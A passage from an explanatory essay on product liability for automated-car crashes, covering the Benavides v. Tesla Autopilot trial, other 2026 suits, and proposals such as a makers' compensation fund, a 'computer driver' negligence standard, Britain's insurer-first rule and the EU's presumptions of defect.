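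That maker could still lose if the pedestrian's expert found a third design, in which the car brakes gently, at 2 m/s², while it waits for the extra frames. With that design, the car would have hit the pedestrian at about 2.8 m/s instead of 4 m/s. A maker that had compared only the one-frame and three-frame designs would need to explain why it never tried this one.

| Test | Car that waits for more frames | Car with the bug |
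|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Maker probably wins | Depends on whether careful testing would have found the bug |
| Consumer expectations | Could go either way | Same result as for the car that waits |
| Risk against utility | Maker probably wins, unless another design does better overall | Pedestrian probably wins |

Whether a bug is a manufacturing defect or a design defect matters because a person who proves a manufacturing defect does not have to propose an alternative design. A bug may seem more like a manufacturing defect because the engineers never intended it, and the plaintiffs in the Autopilot case argued that mistakes in AI software might count as manufacturing defects. Bloom rejected the claim because they had no evidence that the car differed from Tesla's intended design, and she wrote that a manufacturing defect affects a specific product rather than a whole line. On that view,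 a bug copied to every car is a design defect, while an update corrupted on one car could be a manufacturing defect.

### Why "no system is perfect" is not an answer

Under Florida law, a maker does not have to design a product that can never injure anyone, and it is not liable just because a safer design was possible. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* calls how foolproof a product must be an old question in product liability law.

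That protection would defeat a claim that a driverless car should never hit a pedestrian, but not one in which the plaintiff identifies a feasible design and shows that the car would have stopped with it. The car with the bug would still have made mistakes without it, but it would not have hit this pedestrian. The plaintiffs in the Autopilot case similarly replied that they weren't demanding "a perfect car" but one that was "far less deadly".

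A maker can answer such a claim with evidence that the proposed design would not have prevented the crash, or that it would have caused more harm elsewhere. The maker can legitimately cite the accuracy–speed trade-off if it has figures for its own car.

### The 2019 crash in Key Largo

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S along Card Sound Road in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot's cruise control has a 45 mph limit on roads that aren't highways, but McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62 mph (100 km/h). He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

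Much of the evidence in *Benavides v. Tesla* pointed to the driver, McGee. He told the emergency operator that he had been looking down. If he had looked up, he could have seen the junction clearly from at least 1,000 feet (305 metres) away, or 11 seconds at his speed. About 66 seconds before the crash, the dashboard had warned him that the cruise control would not brake while he was overriding it. Both sides accepted that McGee was in a better position than Tesla to avoid the crash in the last five seconds.

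The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it did not sound a warning or apply its emergency brakes. Autopilot shut off 1.65 seconds before the impact, with only a visual alert and no stated reason. The car was then about 46 metres from the Tahoe and would have needed 55 metres to stop with hard braking, but braking immediately would have cut the impact speed to about 25 mph.

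The car had also recorded 23 "strikeouts" on earlier trips in the three months McGee had owned it. In each, Autopilot locked him out for inattentive driving. He often got round the lockouts by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and turning Autopilot on again. Tesla had this record but did not significantly restrict his use of Autopilot.

### What the vehicle data left open

The two sides disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had disabled the emergency braking. If it had, the car may have worked as Tesla designed it, and the issue was whether that design was acceptable. Otherwise, the emergency braking may have failed.

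Missy Cummings, a former NHTSA adviser, testified as an expert for the plaintiffs. She could not tell whether Autopilot had suppressed the emergency braking or the braking had failed by itself, because the two systems depend so heavily on each other. Tesla argued that it had designed the braking to respond to a vehicle ahead in the same lane, not to the side of a parked one. On that account, a faster computer would not have helped, because Tesla had never designed the car to brake in that situation.

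This disagreement also affected the reconstructions. Tesla's expert, Ryan Harrington, ran crash tests with driver assistance off, and the plaintiffs objected that Autopilot had been on in McGee's car. Bloom allowed the tests and left the jury to decide whether McGee had overridden the system. Even a physical reconstruction that matches the speed and road exactly can differ from the crash in which software was in control.

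The plaintiffs also accused Tesla of hiding or losing data from just before the crash, and Tesla said it had made an honest mistake. After the trial, Tesla argued in its *Renewed Motion for Judgment as a Matter of Law* (2025) that the judge should not have admitted this evidence because it prejudiced the jury.

### Three missing features and the state of the art

Bloom dismissed the claims for manufacturing defect and negligent misrepresentation before trial. The jury heard strict-liability claims for design defect and failure to warn, so it could award ordinary damages without finding Tesla negligent.

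The plaintiffs argued that the car should have had three more features, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla's appeal:

- geofencing, which would have kept Autopilot from operating on that road
- a camera to check that the driver was watching the road
- automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane

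Of the three features the plaintiffs wanted, only the braking feature concerned how the software should have responded to the parked Tahoe. They wanted the other two because they believed Autopilot made drivers complacent. The owner's manual limited Autopilot's steering feature to highways and limited-access roads, but Tesla let drivers turn it on elsewhere.

Tesla replied that its design matched the state of the art. A Florida statute requires courts to judge a design by the scientific and technical knowledge that existed when the maker built the product, not when the injury happened. The Chamber argues that no car in 2019 could have prevented this crash and that the three features were neither standard nor widely available.

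But engineers may know how to build safeguards that most companies don't use. The plaintiffs pointed out that General Motors' Super Cruise already prevented drivers from using it outside its operational design domain. The NTSB had recommended such limits in 2017. Tesla's car could evidently tell that Card Sound Road was not a highway, since it applied the 45 mph limit there. This makes it hard to argue that geofencing was beyond the technology of the time, although geofencing would not have stopped McGee from speeding or dropping his phone.

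The Chamber's argument about braking is stronger. The Chamber contends that a car designed to brake for hazards outside its lane would also brake more often for hazards that aren't there, and the car behind might hit it. This is close to the trade-off excuse, but business groups are making the argument rather than Tesla, and it concerns false alarms rather than speed. The brief cites a 2019 newspaper article about drivers' complaints but gives no figures for how many needless stops the feature would cause or how many crashes it would prevent. It doesn't identify a similar safety drawback for geofencing or the camera.

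The Chamber also warns that Tesla could have reduced its liability by leaving out driver assistance, which might lead to more deaths. That is a serious concern if such systems prevent more crashes than they cause. But it doesn't fully address the plaintiffs' argument that Autopilot itself had made McGee less attentive.

The state-of-the-art defence would help the maker of the imagined car that waits, because the pedestrian could not rely on a better detector invented after the car was built. The defence would do little for the maker of the car with the bug, since engineers already knew how to keep a braking command from sitting in a queue.

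Software updates make the defence harder to apply. If a maker built a car in 2024 and replaced its driving software a month before a crash in 2026, a court might have to decide whether to apply the defence as of the car's date or the update's. The later date seems fairer for a fault in the new software, because the maker had two more years of knowledge when it wrote the code.

### When several faults combine

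Tesla argued that McGee was the only cause of the crash. Bloom explained that under Florida law an injury can have several legal causes, and none has to be the main one. The plaintiffs had to show that a defect was more likely than not a substantial factor in causing the injury, which means the manufacturer wins if the evidence is evenly balanced.

The plaintiffs' experts conceded that McGee might have reached for his phone even without Autopilot. But Judge Bloom left causation to the jury, because the experts had a reliable basis for saying that Autopilot's design had made him less attentive. The plaintiffs did not have to rule out every other explanation for the crash.

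The problem is harder when one car has two software delays. Suppose a third imagined car waits for extra frames and also has the bug, so it takes 0.6 seconds to respond and hits the pedestrian at 6.6 m/s. Removing the bug would reduce the impact speed to 4 m/s but not prevent the collision. If the wait is justified, the maker can truthfully say the car would have hit the pedestrian even without the bug.

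That should not end the case, because the bug more than doubled the energy of the impact. US courts can hold a maker liable for the extra harm a defect causes, which lawyers call enhanced injury. The pedestrian would need a medical or engineering expert to estimate which injuries would have occurred at 4 m/s. A claim that removing the bug would have prevented the collision would fail.

### The cost of expert proof

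Florida law requires expert testimony to prove a design defect. Before the jury hears an expert testify, a federal judge decides whether the expert is qualified, reliable and helpful. In *Benavides*, the plaintiffs needed Cummings to explain how drivers respond to automation and Alan Moore to explain how the crash happened. The suit began in April 2021 and took more than four years to reach a verdict.

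A claim can fail before trial if the plaintiff has no expert. Insurance Journal (2026) reported in January that Tesla had won a suit in which a driver named Wilson-Wolf blamed a crash on the car's touchscreen. Wilson-Wolf had not named an expert, offered evidence that a safer design was feasible, or ruled out other causes. The judge found too little evidence to put the claim before a jury, which doesn't show that the touchscreen was safe.

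The need for experts also affects which crashes are studied closely. Suppose analysing the software costs $300,000 and the injury claim is worth $100,000. A lawyer paid from the damages would have no reason to take the case, even if the bug was obvious. Damages for a death or permanent disability could cover the expense, but damages for a broken wrist probably couldn't.

In some cases, Florida lets a jury presume that a product was defective if it malfunctioned in normal use. *Product-Defect Presumption Lives On* (Rabb, 2026) reports that an appeals court upheld a $103 million award against Ford after a modified Mustang exploded. An explosion is plainly a malfunction, but it is less clear how the presumption would work for driving software. If a car stopped late, the injured person might first have to show that this was a malfunction rather than the result of a justified setting.

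### Later repairs and other crashes

A quick repair on the same hardware points to an engineering fault, but a jury may never hear about the repair. Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence bars using repairs made after an injury to prove negligence or a defect, so that companies aren't afraid to make their products safer. *Defective Logic* (2025), by Faegre Drinker, a law firm that advertises its product-liability practice, argues that the rule also covers recalls. California allows evidence of later repairs in strict-liability cases.

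Under an exception to the federal rule, a court may admit evidence of a later repair to show that a precaution was feasible, if the maker disputes this. A maker that calls a crash an unavoidable trade-off because no known system could have responded sooner is disputing feasibility, so the court may admit evidence that the maker's own engineers fixed the problem a month later. The maker would be safer admitting that the repair was possible and arguing that its earlier design was still reasonable.

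The rule also doesn't exclude evidence of repairs that a maker completed before the injury. If a car illegally passes a school bus in October, the maker repairs the software in November, and another of its cars hits a child in January, the child's family could use the repair to show that the maker knew about the problem.

Tesla recalled Autopilot after the Key Largo crash. According to the *Order Denying Motion to Strike* from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, Judge Bloom had said that the recall report was likely covered by the rule on later repairs, but had not yet decided whether the jury could see it. Cummings thought the recall remedy would probably have prevented the crash because it would have suspended McGee from using Autopilot that day.

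Courts also admit evidence of other crashes only if they were substantially similar to the one at issue. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Order on Admissibility of Other Accidents* (2025) applied that test to three earlier Autopilot crashes. After the trial, Tesla complained that the jury had heard about crashes that were too different. The requirement is sensible for fleet evidence, since Waymo's school bus violations looked alike but had at least two causes. But it can be hard for an injured person to meet, because showing that two crashes had the same cause may require the maker's logs from both.

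### The verdict and the appeal

On 1 August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. *Benavides v. Tesla*, by the defence-side law firm WSHB, calls the verdict the first in the US against Tesla in a wrongful-death case tied directly to Autopilot's operation. Tesla's share of the compensatory damages was about $43 million, which implies a compensatory total of roughly $130 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Electrek (2026) reported that Tesla had refused to settle for $60 million before the trial.

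McGee had settled with the plaintiffs separately, and they acknowledged that Tesla would not have to pay McGee's share, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Parties' Motions in Limine*. The 33% is the jury's judgment of Tesla's responsibility, not a finding that software caused a third of the crash. It also doesn't show which missing feature persuaded the jury, or whether the jurors thought the emergency braking had failed.

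Tesla asked Bloom to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. She refused in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supported" the verdict, as Claims Journal (2026) reported. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), listed the appeal as pending in August, and no ruling appears to have followed by early December.

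The punitive damages look more vulnerable than the rest. Florida law allows them only with clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence. In *Tesla v. Banner*, a 2025 case over another Autopilot crash, a Florida appeals court rejected punitive damages because the system was state of the art and Tesla had repeatedly warned drivers not to misuse it. Tesla also argues that Florida law caps punitive damages at three times the compensatory award, which would reduce them to about $129 million. Even if Tesla wins on punitive damages, the finding that its design was defective could stand.

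Florida's attorney general has supported Tesla in the appeal. According to Electrek, a state bill to limit the liability of makers of advanced driving systems contained similar arguments, but it died in committee in March 2026.

### From Autopilot to driverless cars

Autopilot is a Level 2 driver-assistance system, not an ADS, so the *Benavides* verdict applies only partly to driverless cars. McGee had a legal duty to watch the road, and the jury assigned him two thirds of the responsibility. A driverless car has no driver to take that share, although a jury could still blame a pedestrian or the driver of another vehicle.

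The driver-monitoring claim has no direct counterpart when nobody is in the driver's seat, though it would still be relevant to test cars with a safety operator, such as Uber's in Tempe. The geofencing claim applies more easily, because the maker of an ADS also decides where the system may drive. A plaintiff could argue that a company should have kept its cars off freeways once it knew they sometimes entered closed lanes.

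The braking claim would probably be stronger against the maker of a driverless car. Tesla could say that stopping for the Tahoe was McGee's job, while the maker of an ADS has taken over that job.

The $243 million total is a poor guide to what a driverless-car maker might have to pay. Most of it is punitive damages, and the jury heard Elon Musk's statements about what Autopilot could do, which Tesla says prejudiced the trial. The verdict also doesn't bind other courts. The Eleventh Circuit's ruling will matter more if it explains how Florida's design-defect tests apply to driving software.

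### Lawsuits and settlements in 2026

A dispute like the one over McGee's accelerator has already followed another crash. On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 crashed into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed Martha Avila, 76. Her family sued Tesla and the driver, Michael Butler, for more than $1 million plus punitive damages (Stan, 2026, *Tesla sued over fatal Texas crash the driver says happened on Autopilot*). Butler told the sheriff's office that an automated driving system was on, but investigators had not confirmed this.

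Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, gave a different account on social media, saying that Butler overrode the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down and that the car reached 73 mph. The family's lawyer told ABC News (*Family sues Tesla after woman killed by vehicle allegedly in self-driving mode*, 2026) that Tesla evidently had the data but the family did not. A full accelerator press would be strong evidence against Butler, and Elluswamy may be right that it happened, but the family had no way to check his claim when he made it.

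Tesla settled another case in September 2026, before it reached a jury. Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez died in February 2023 when his Model S hit a fire truck on a California freeway at about 70 mph. Data from the car showed that Autopilot had been on about 12 minutes before the crash. The family argued that Tesla's advertising had led him to trust Autopilot too much, while Tesla said he had ignored its warnings. The terms are confidential, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death*, so the public doesn't know whether Tesla settled because of the evidence, the cost of a trial or the risk of another large verdict.

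Fortune (2025) reported that jury trials over Tesla crashes are rare because the suits usually end in dismissal or settlement. Uber's settlement over the Tempe crash and the penalties against Cruise also produced no ruling on the design of an ADS.

Settlements can get injured people money sooner and spare them the risk of losing. But when the terms and evidence stay secret, the next claimant may have to pay experts to find the same fault again. The cases that reach a jury may also be unusual, because a manufacturer has good reason to settle when its records are damaging and to go to trial when it can blame the driver. Counting verdicts therefore can't show how often engineering faults cause crashes.

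## Liability rules that reduce the need to prove an engineering fault

An injured person who cannot afford experts cannot prove that a software fault, such as a braking command delayed in a queue, caused the crash. Some legal scholars therefore argue that courts should not have to identify the fault. The injured person would need to show only that an automated car hurt them, or that it drove worse than a careful person would have.

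Abraham and Rabin (2019) make this argument in detail in *Automated Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents*. They accept that existing law could in principle handle a crash in which an automated car fails to detect a cyclist against the sky and sun. But the cyclist would have to propose a reasonable alternative design, which they expect to become harder as manufacturers' software grows more alike and keeps changing through machine learning. They also grant that some hazards appear too suddenly for any reasonable engineering to handle, and ask where that point lies. A court would face the same question if a manufacturer blamed a crash on the trade-off between accuracy and speed. Abraham and Rabin propose removing that question from injury claims.

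Cost is another reason to reduce the need to prove an engineering fault. A 1986 study found that injured people ended up with 52% of the money spent on car-accident cases, and a 1991 study estimated that a true no-fault scheme would cut transaction costs from 33% to 26%. That saving is modest, but the estimate is for ordinary crashes, and disputes about driving software need more expensive experts.

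### Makers pay for injuries

Abraham and Rabin model their scheme, Manufacturer Enterprise Responsibility, on workers' compensation, under which US employers pay for injuries at work without anyone having to prove fault. Congress would create a single national fund financed by the makers of highly automated cars. An injured passenger, pedestrian or cyclist would file a claim with the car owner's insurer, which would pass it to the fund. The fund would pay if the injury arose "out of the operation" of the car, and an administrative judge would settle disputes.

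The fund would cover medical bills after small deductibles, up to $1 million in lost wages, and up to $500,000 for specified permanent or long-term injuries. The heirs of someone who died could receive up to $1 million. In return, injured people would lose the right to sue the maker for ordinary damages, even if the brakes had failed.

The fund would not pay for injuries caused by the owner's negligence, such as failing to install software updates, but it would have to prove that negligence. It would also reject a claim from a pedestrian who "stepped directly in front of" a car. Abraham and Rabin expect such cases to be rare, but this exclusion could cause more trouble than they suggest, because manufacturers will argue that no system could have avoided a pedestrian who stepped out suddenly. If fund officials have to decide whether a better car could have stopped, they will again be looking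 for an engineering fault.

The scheme would start once about 25% of registered vehicles could drive without a human ready to take over, though the scheme's designers call that figure a placeholder. The US has roughly 290 million registered vehicles, so the threshold would be more than 70 million. By comparison, Waymo's November 2026 recall covered 4,488 vehicles. Starting earlier with volunteers would be risky, because a manufacturer facing many lawsuits over a bad design might join to save money instead of changing the design.

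### Treating the computer as a driver

Widen and Koopman (2023), in *Winning the Imitation Game*, propose a smaller change that legislatures could make now: the law would recognise a "computer driver", and an injured person could sue the maker for that driver's negligence. The court would judge the driving, not the engineers' care. Koopman (2023), in *A Liability (Duty of Care) Approach for Automated Vehicles in Three Parts*, sets the standard at a reasonable driver rather than an average one, and would keep product liability in its usual role. The statute that Widen and Koopman (2024) drafted in *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicle* uses an attentive and unimpaired human as the standard, much like Britain's "careful and competent" driver.

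Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, give the example of a driverless car that runs a red light and kills a pedestrian while its passenger sleeps. A human driver who did this without an excuse would be negligent simply for breaking the traffic law. Under their proposal, the computer would be treated as negligent for the same reason, and nobody would need to know whether the software had missed the light or misjudged it. They argue that the fleet's good record would not excuse the maker either, just as saving 1,000 lives would not excuse a person who commits a homicide.

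Under this standard, if a careful person would have stopped, the maker has to pay even if the accuracy–speed trade-off meant that no known computer could have. The negligence claim fails if a careful person would also have hit the pedestrian, even if a bug made the crash worse. For example, the imagined car with a queued braking command responded in 0.4 seconds and hit a pedestrian at 4 m/s. A person who took 0.7 seconds would have hit her at about 7.6 m/s, so she would have to bring a product claim and prove the bug.

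Courts have already loosened the idea of fault for human drivers, so calling a computer negligent may be less odd than it sounds. *Automated Vehicle Liability and AI* quotes an Australian law reform commission's 1984 observation that fault had lost much of its original meaning in motor accident cases. A court can find a driver negligent for a brief lapse without thinking the driver is a bad person.

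### The insurer pays first

In Britain, Part 1 of the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* makes the insurer liable for an accident that an insured automated vehicle causes while driving itself. The injured person can claim from the insurer without showing a defect or negligence. The car need only have partly caused the accident, but the insurer can pay less if the injured person also contributed to it.

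The person in the driver's seat can also claim. The insurer can then recover what it paid from the vehicle and software makers, as Clyde & Co's *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 completes journey and receives Royal Assent* (2018) explains. It must show that they are liable under existing law, according to HSF Kramer's *Green light for new Automated and Electric Vehicles Act* (2018). The dispute over the software still takes place, but the injured person has already been paid.

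An insurer that pays crash victims and then tries to recover the money from the vehicle's maker can spread the cost of expert analysis over many claims. No lawyer would spend $300,000 on analysis for one $100,000 injury, but an insurer that had paid 50 such claims would have $5 million to recover and could use one analysis for all of them. This advantage disappears if the maker owns the fleet and insures it through its own insurance company, because the insurer would then have little reason to investigate its owner.

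### Europe's presumptions of defect

The European Union still bases liability on a defect but has made the defect easier to prove. Its revised Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, which replaces one from 1985, makes clear that software is a product, so a person can bring a claim over driving software without having to argue that point. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. The injured person doesn't have to show that the maker was careless.

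The claim would go through several steps:

1. The injured person presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. A court can then order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets.
2. If the maker doesn't disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective. It does the same if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the harm in ordinary use.
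3. Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the harm if the harm is typical of such a defect.
4. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the injured person only has to show that a defect, or its causal role, is likely. The court then presumes it.
5. The maker can rebut any of these presumptions with evidence.

A manufacturer that hands over ten million lines of log data therefore can't avoid liability just because nobody can interpret them. But the injured person still has to show that a defect is likely, and the crash alone may not be enough to show that.

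The maker also has a defence if scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. The test is the best accessible knowledge, not what the company's engineers knew, and it covers the period when the maker still controlled the product through updates. Member states can remove this defence under certain conditions.

I doubt that this defence would cover the accuracy–speed trade-off, because engineers already know that detectors sometimes miss people. In 2001, the English High Court considered a similar problem under the 1985 directive. Blood suppliers knew that some donated blood carried hepatitis C, but for a time they could not tell which bags did. The court held that the defence does not cover a known risk, even if nobody can detect it in a particular bag. That is one national court's reading of the older law. A car maker could still argue that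 its car was not defective, because people aren't entitled to expect it to avoid every sudden hazard.

The new rules apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and member states must put them into national law by that date. Germany's justice ministry published a draft law in September 2025, but governments often miss such deadlines. If a country is late, an injured person generally can't enforce the directive directly against a company, although judges must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can. A delay should matter little at first because cars already on the market stay under the older rules, though a software update that substantially changes an older car may bring it under the new ones.

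The European Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims but abandoned it in early 2025, as *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) notes.

### One crash under four sets of rules

Suppose an empty driverless car is travelling at 12 m/s (43 km/h) along a well-lit street. A woman crossing outside a crosswalk is in plain view for four seconds before impact, but the car brakes only in the last half second and hits her at 8.5 m/s. Street video shows all this. The maker won't release its logs and says only that no system can be perfect in a split second.

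The woman's broken leg heals, but it has cost her 60,000 in medical bills and 25,000 in lost wages, in the local currency. A court would award another 15,000 for pain and find her 25% to blame.

| Rules | Who pays her | What she must prove | What the other side can prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abraham and Rabin | The makers' fund, about 84,000 | The car's operation injured her | She stepped directly in front of it |
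| Widen and Koopman | The maker, 75,000 | A careful driver would have avoided her | She was partly to blame |
| Britain | The insurer, 75,000 | The car was driving itself and at least partly caused the accident | She was partly to blame |
| EU | The maker, 75,000 if the claim succeeds | A plausible claim, then a likely defect if the maker discloses its evidence | The car had no defect, or the defect didn't cause the injury |

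The fund pays more in this case because it ignores her share of the blame, although it pays nothing for pain from an injury that heals. Under the computer-driver rule, she could prove her case from the video. A human driver who took 1.5 seconds to respond would have needed about 28 metres to stop, and the car had about 47. But if her lawyer took a third of the award, she would keep 50,000. In the few US states where any fault by the injured person bars a negligence claim, she would get nothing.

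In the EU, if the maker ignored a court order to disclose the car's logs, the court would presume that the car was defective. It would also presume that the defect caused the injury, because being hit is a typical result of a car braking late. In an ordinary US defect claim, the injured person would need an expert to propose a better design.

Her position would be much weaker if she had stepped out from behind a van half a second before the impact. The fund might reject her claim, a careful human driver would probably have hit her too, and a British insurer could argue that the car did not cause the accident. In the EU, she would struggle to show that a defect was likely. All four sets of rules therefore deal well with a maker that claims the car had only a split second to react when it had four seconds, but they leave room for dispute when the claim is true.

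### Would makers still look for the cause?

One objection to paying without proof of fault is that nobody may bother to find the fault. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over memos and put its engineers under oath, as the Autopilot trial in Florida did. A claim on a fund requires only a medical bill and evidence that the car was involved. The maker could treat the payments as a cost of doing business, and other companies would never learn what went wrong.

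How the fund collects money could make this worse, because Abraham and Rabin would at first charge makers by market share. If a company with 10% of the market released a bug that added $50 million in claims, it would pay only $5 million and its competitors would pay the rest. Once there was enough data, the fund would charge each maker according to the injuries its own cars caused, and the company would then pay for nearly all of the damage.

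A maker that pays for every crash has more reason to prevent crashes than one that pays only when someone proves a defect. Suppose a bug injures 20 people a year, each with losses of $100,000, and fixing it would cost $1 million. If only two of them can afford to sue, the maker pays $200,000 a year and may leave the bug alone. If it has to compensate all 20, it pays $2 million a year, so the fix would pay for itself in six months.

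The maker would also have to pay for crashes that result from an inherent limit. Abraham and Rabin see this as an advantage because it gives makers a reason to research ways to prevent crashes that are unavoidable today. A negligence rule gives them much less reason to do so, since a maker that has taken reasonable care owes nothing for the crashes that remain.

Courts can also set the wrong standard of care. The Cato Institute's *Should Automakers Be Responsible for Accidents* warns that carmakers may spend too little on safety if judges rely on industry custom, and too much if judges demand more than is worthwhile. US judges don't always defer to custom. *Catastrophic Liability* recalls a 1932 case in which a court found that a tugboat without a working radio receiver fell short of reasonable care, even though such boats commonly had none. If the company had to pay regardless of fault,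 judges would not have to decide how much safety spending is enough.

I find the reply convincing about the maker's own engineers, who have the logs and would save the company money by using them. It doesn't show that anyone else would learn the cause. A maker could quietly repair its own software while a competitor's cars kept making the same mistake. Helen Nissenbaum, whose 1996 essay described scapegoating the computer, recommended strict liability for software makers but distinguished compensation from accountability. Payment without proof of fault would therefore work better alongside compulsory logging and an independent agency that investigates serious crashes.

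Some proposals would avoid the search for a fault by protecting the maker from liability. The law professor Mark Geistfeld would shield a company from design-defect claims if premarket testing showed its cars were at least twice as safe as conventional ones and the company had warned buyers about the remaining risks. Abraham and Rabin think this standard is too easy to satisfy, and point out that a chainsaw's guard can be badly designed even if the saw is twice as safe as one with no guard. *Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet* (2023), a review, describes other proposals to cap damages or to limit liability for makers that take reasonable steps to control risk. Such protections might get autonomous cars on the road sooner, but some injured people would bear the cost of a fault that the maker could have repaired.

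### Where someone still has to find the cause

Knowing that a fleet has injured 30 people is enough to compensate them, but engineers can't repair the software through a recall until they know what it did wrong. A compensation fund could at least help NHTSA decide where to look by recording the software version in every claim.

Abraham and Rabin would still let people sue for punitive damages where state law allows, because ordinary payments may not deter the worst conduct. They cite Volkswagen's emissions cheating and the ignition-switch defect at General Motors as possible examples. Because punitive damages depend on what the company knew, anyone suing for them would need the fault lists and dated memos that the fund otherwise makes unnecessary.

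Prosecutors have to prove even more, usually that a particular person or company committed a crime. Gless and Ligeti (2023), in *Regulating driving automation in the European Union*, note that the EU's plans for automated driving had not yet dealt with criminal liability. Koopman and Widen want the standards of criminal negligence to apply to computer drivers as well, with the maker held responsible. A court could then judge the driving without examining the code, but to charge an individual engineer or manager, prosecutors would have to trace the failure to that person's decisions.

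Blame is hardest to divide when a person and a computer share the driving. In *The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles*, Widen and Koopman distinguish testing, autonomous, supervisory and conventional driving, and propose rules for when responsibility passes between the human and the computer. Their draft statute would bar a court from blaming the human for a crash that happens within a set time after the computer hands over control. This is meant to stop manufacturers from using the human as what Koopman calls a "moral crumple zone", someone who absorbs the blame for the machine's failure.

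Companies also have to divide the cost among themselves. Under the fund, a carmaker would pay first and rely on its contracts to recover money from a supplier. If the carmaker blamed a slow chip on a supplier's bug, as Elon Musk did in December 2026, the two companies would still have to establish whose mistake it was.

All of these rules also depend on knowing whether a person or the computer was driving. Investigators of the two fatal Ford crashes could establish this only with Ford's help. A British insurer or an American fund would face the same problem if a car's owner said the computer had been driving and the maker denied it.
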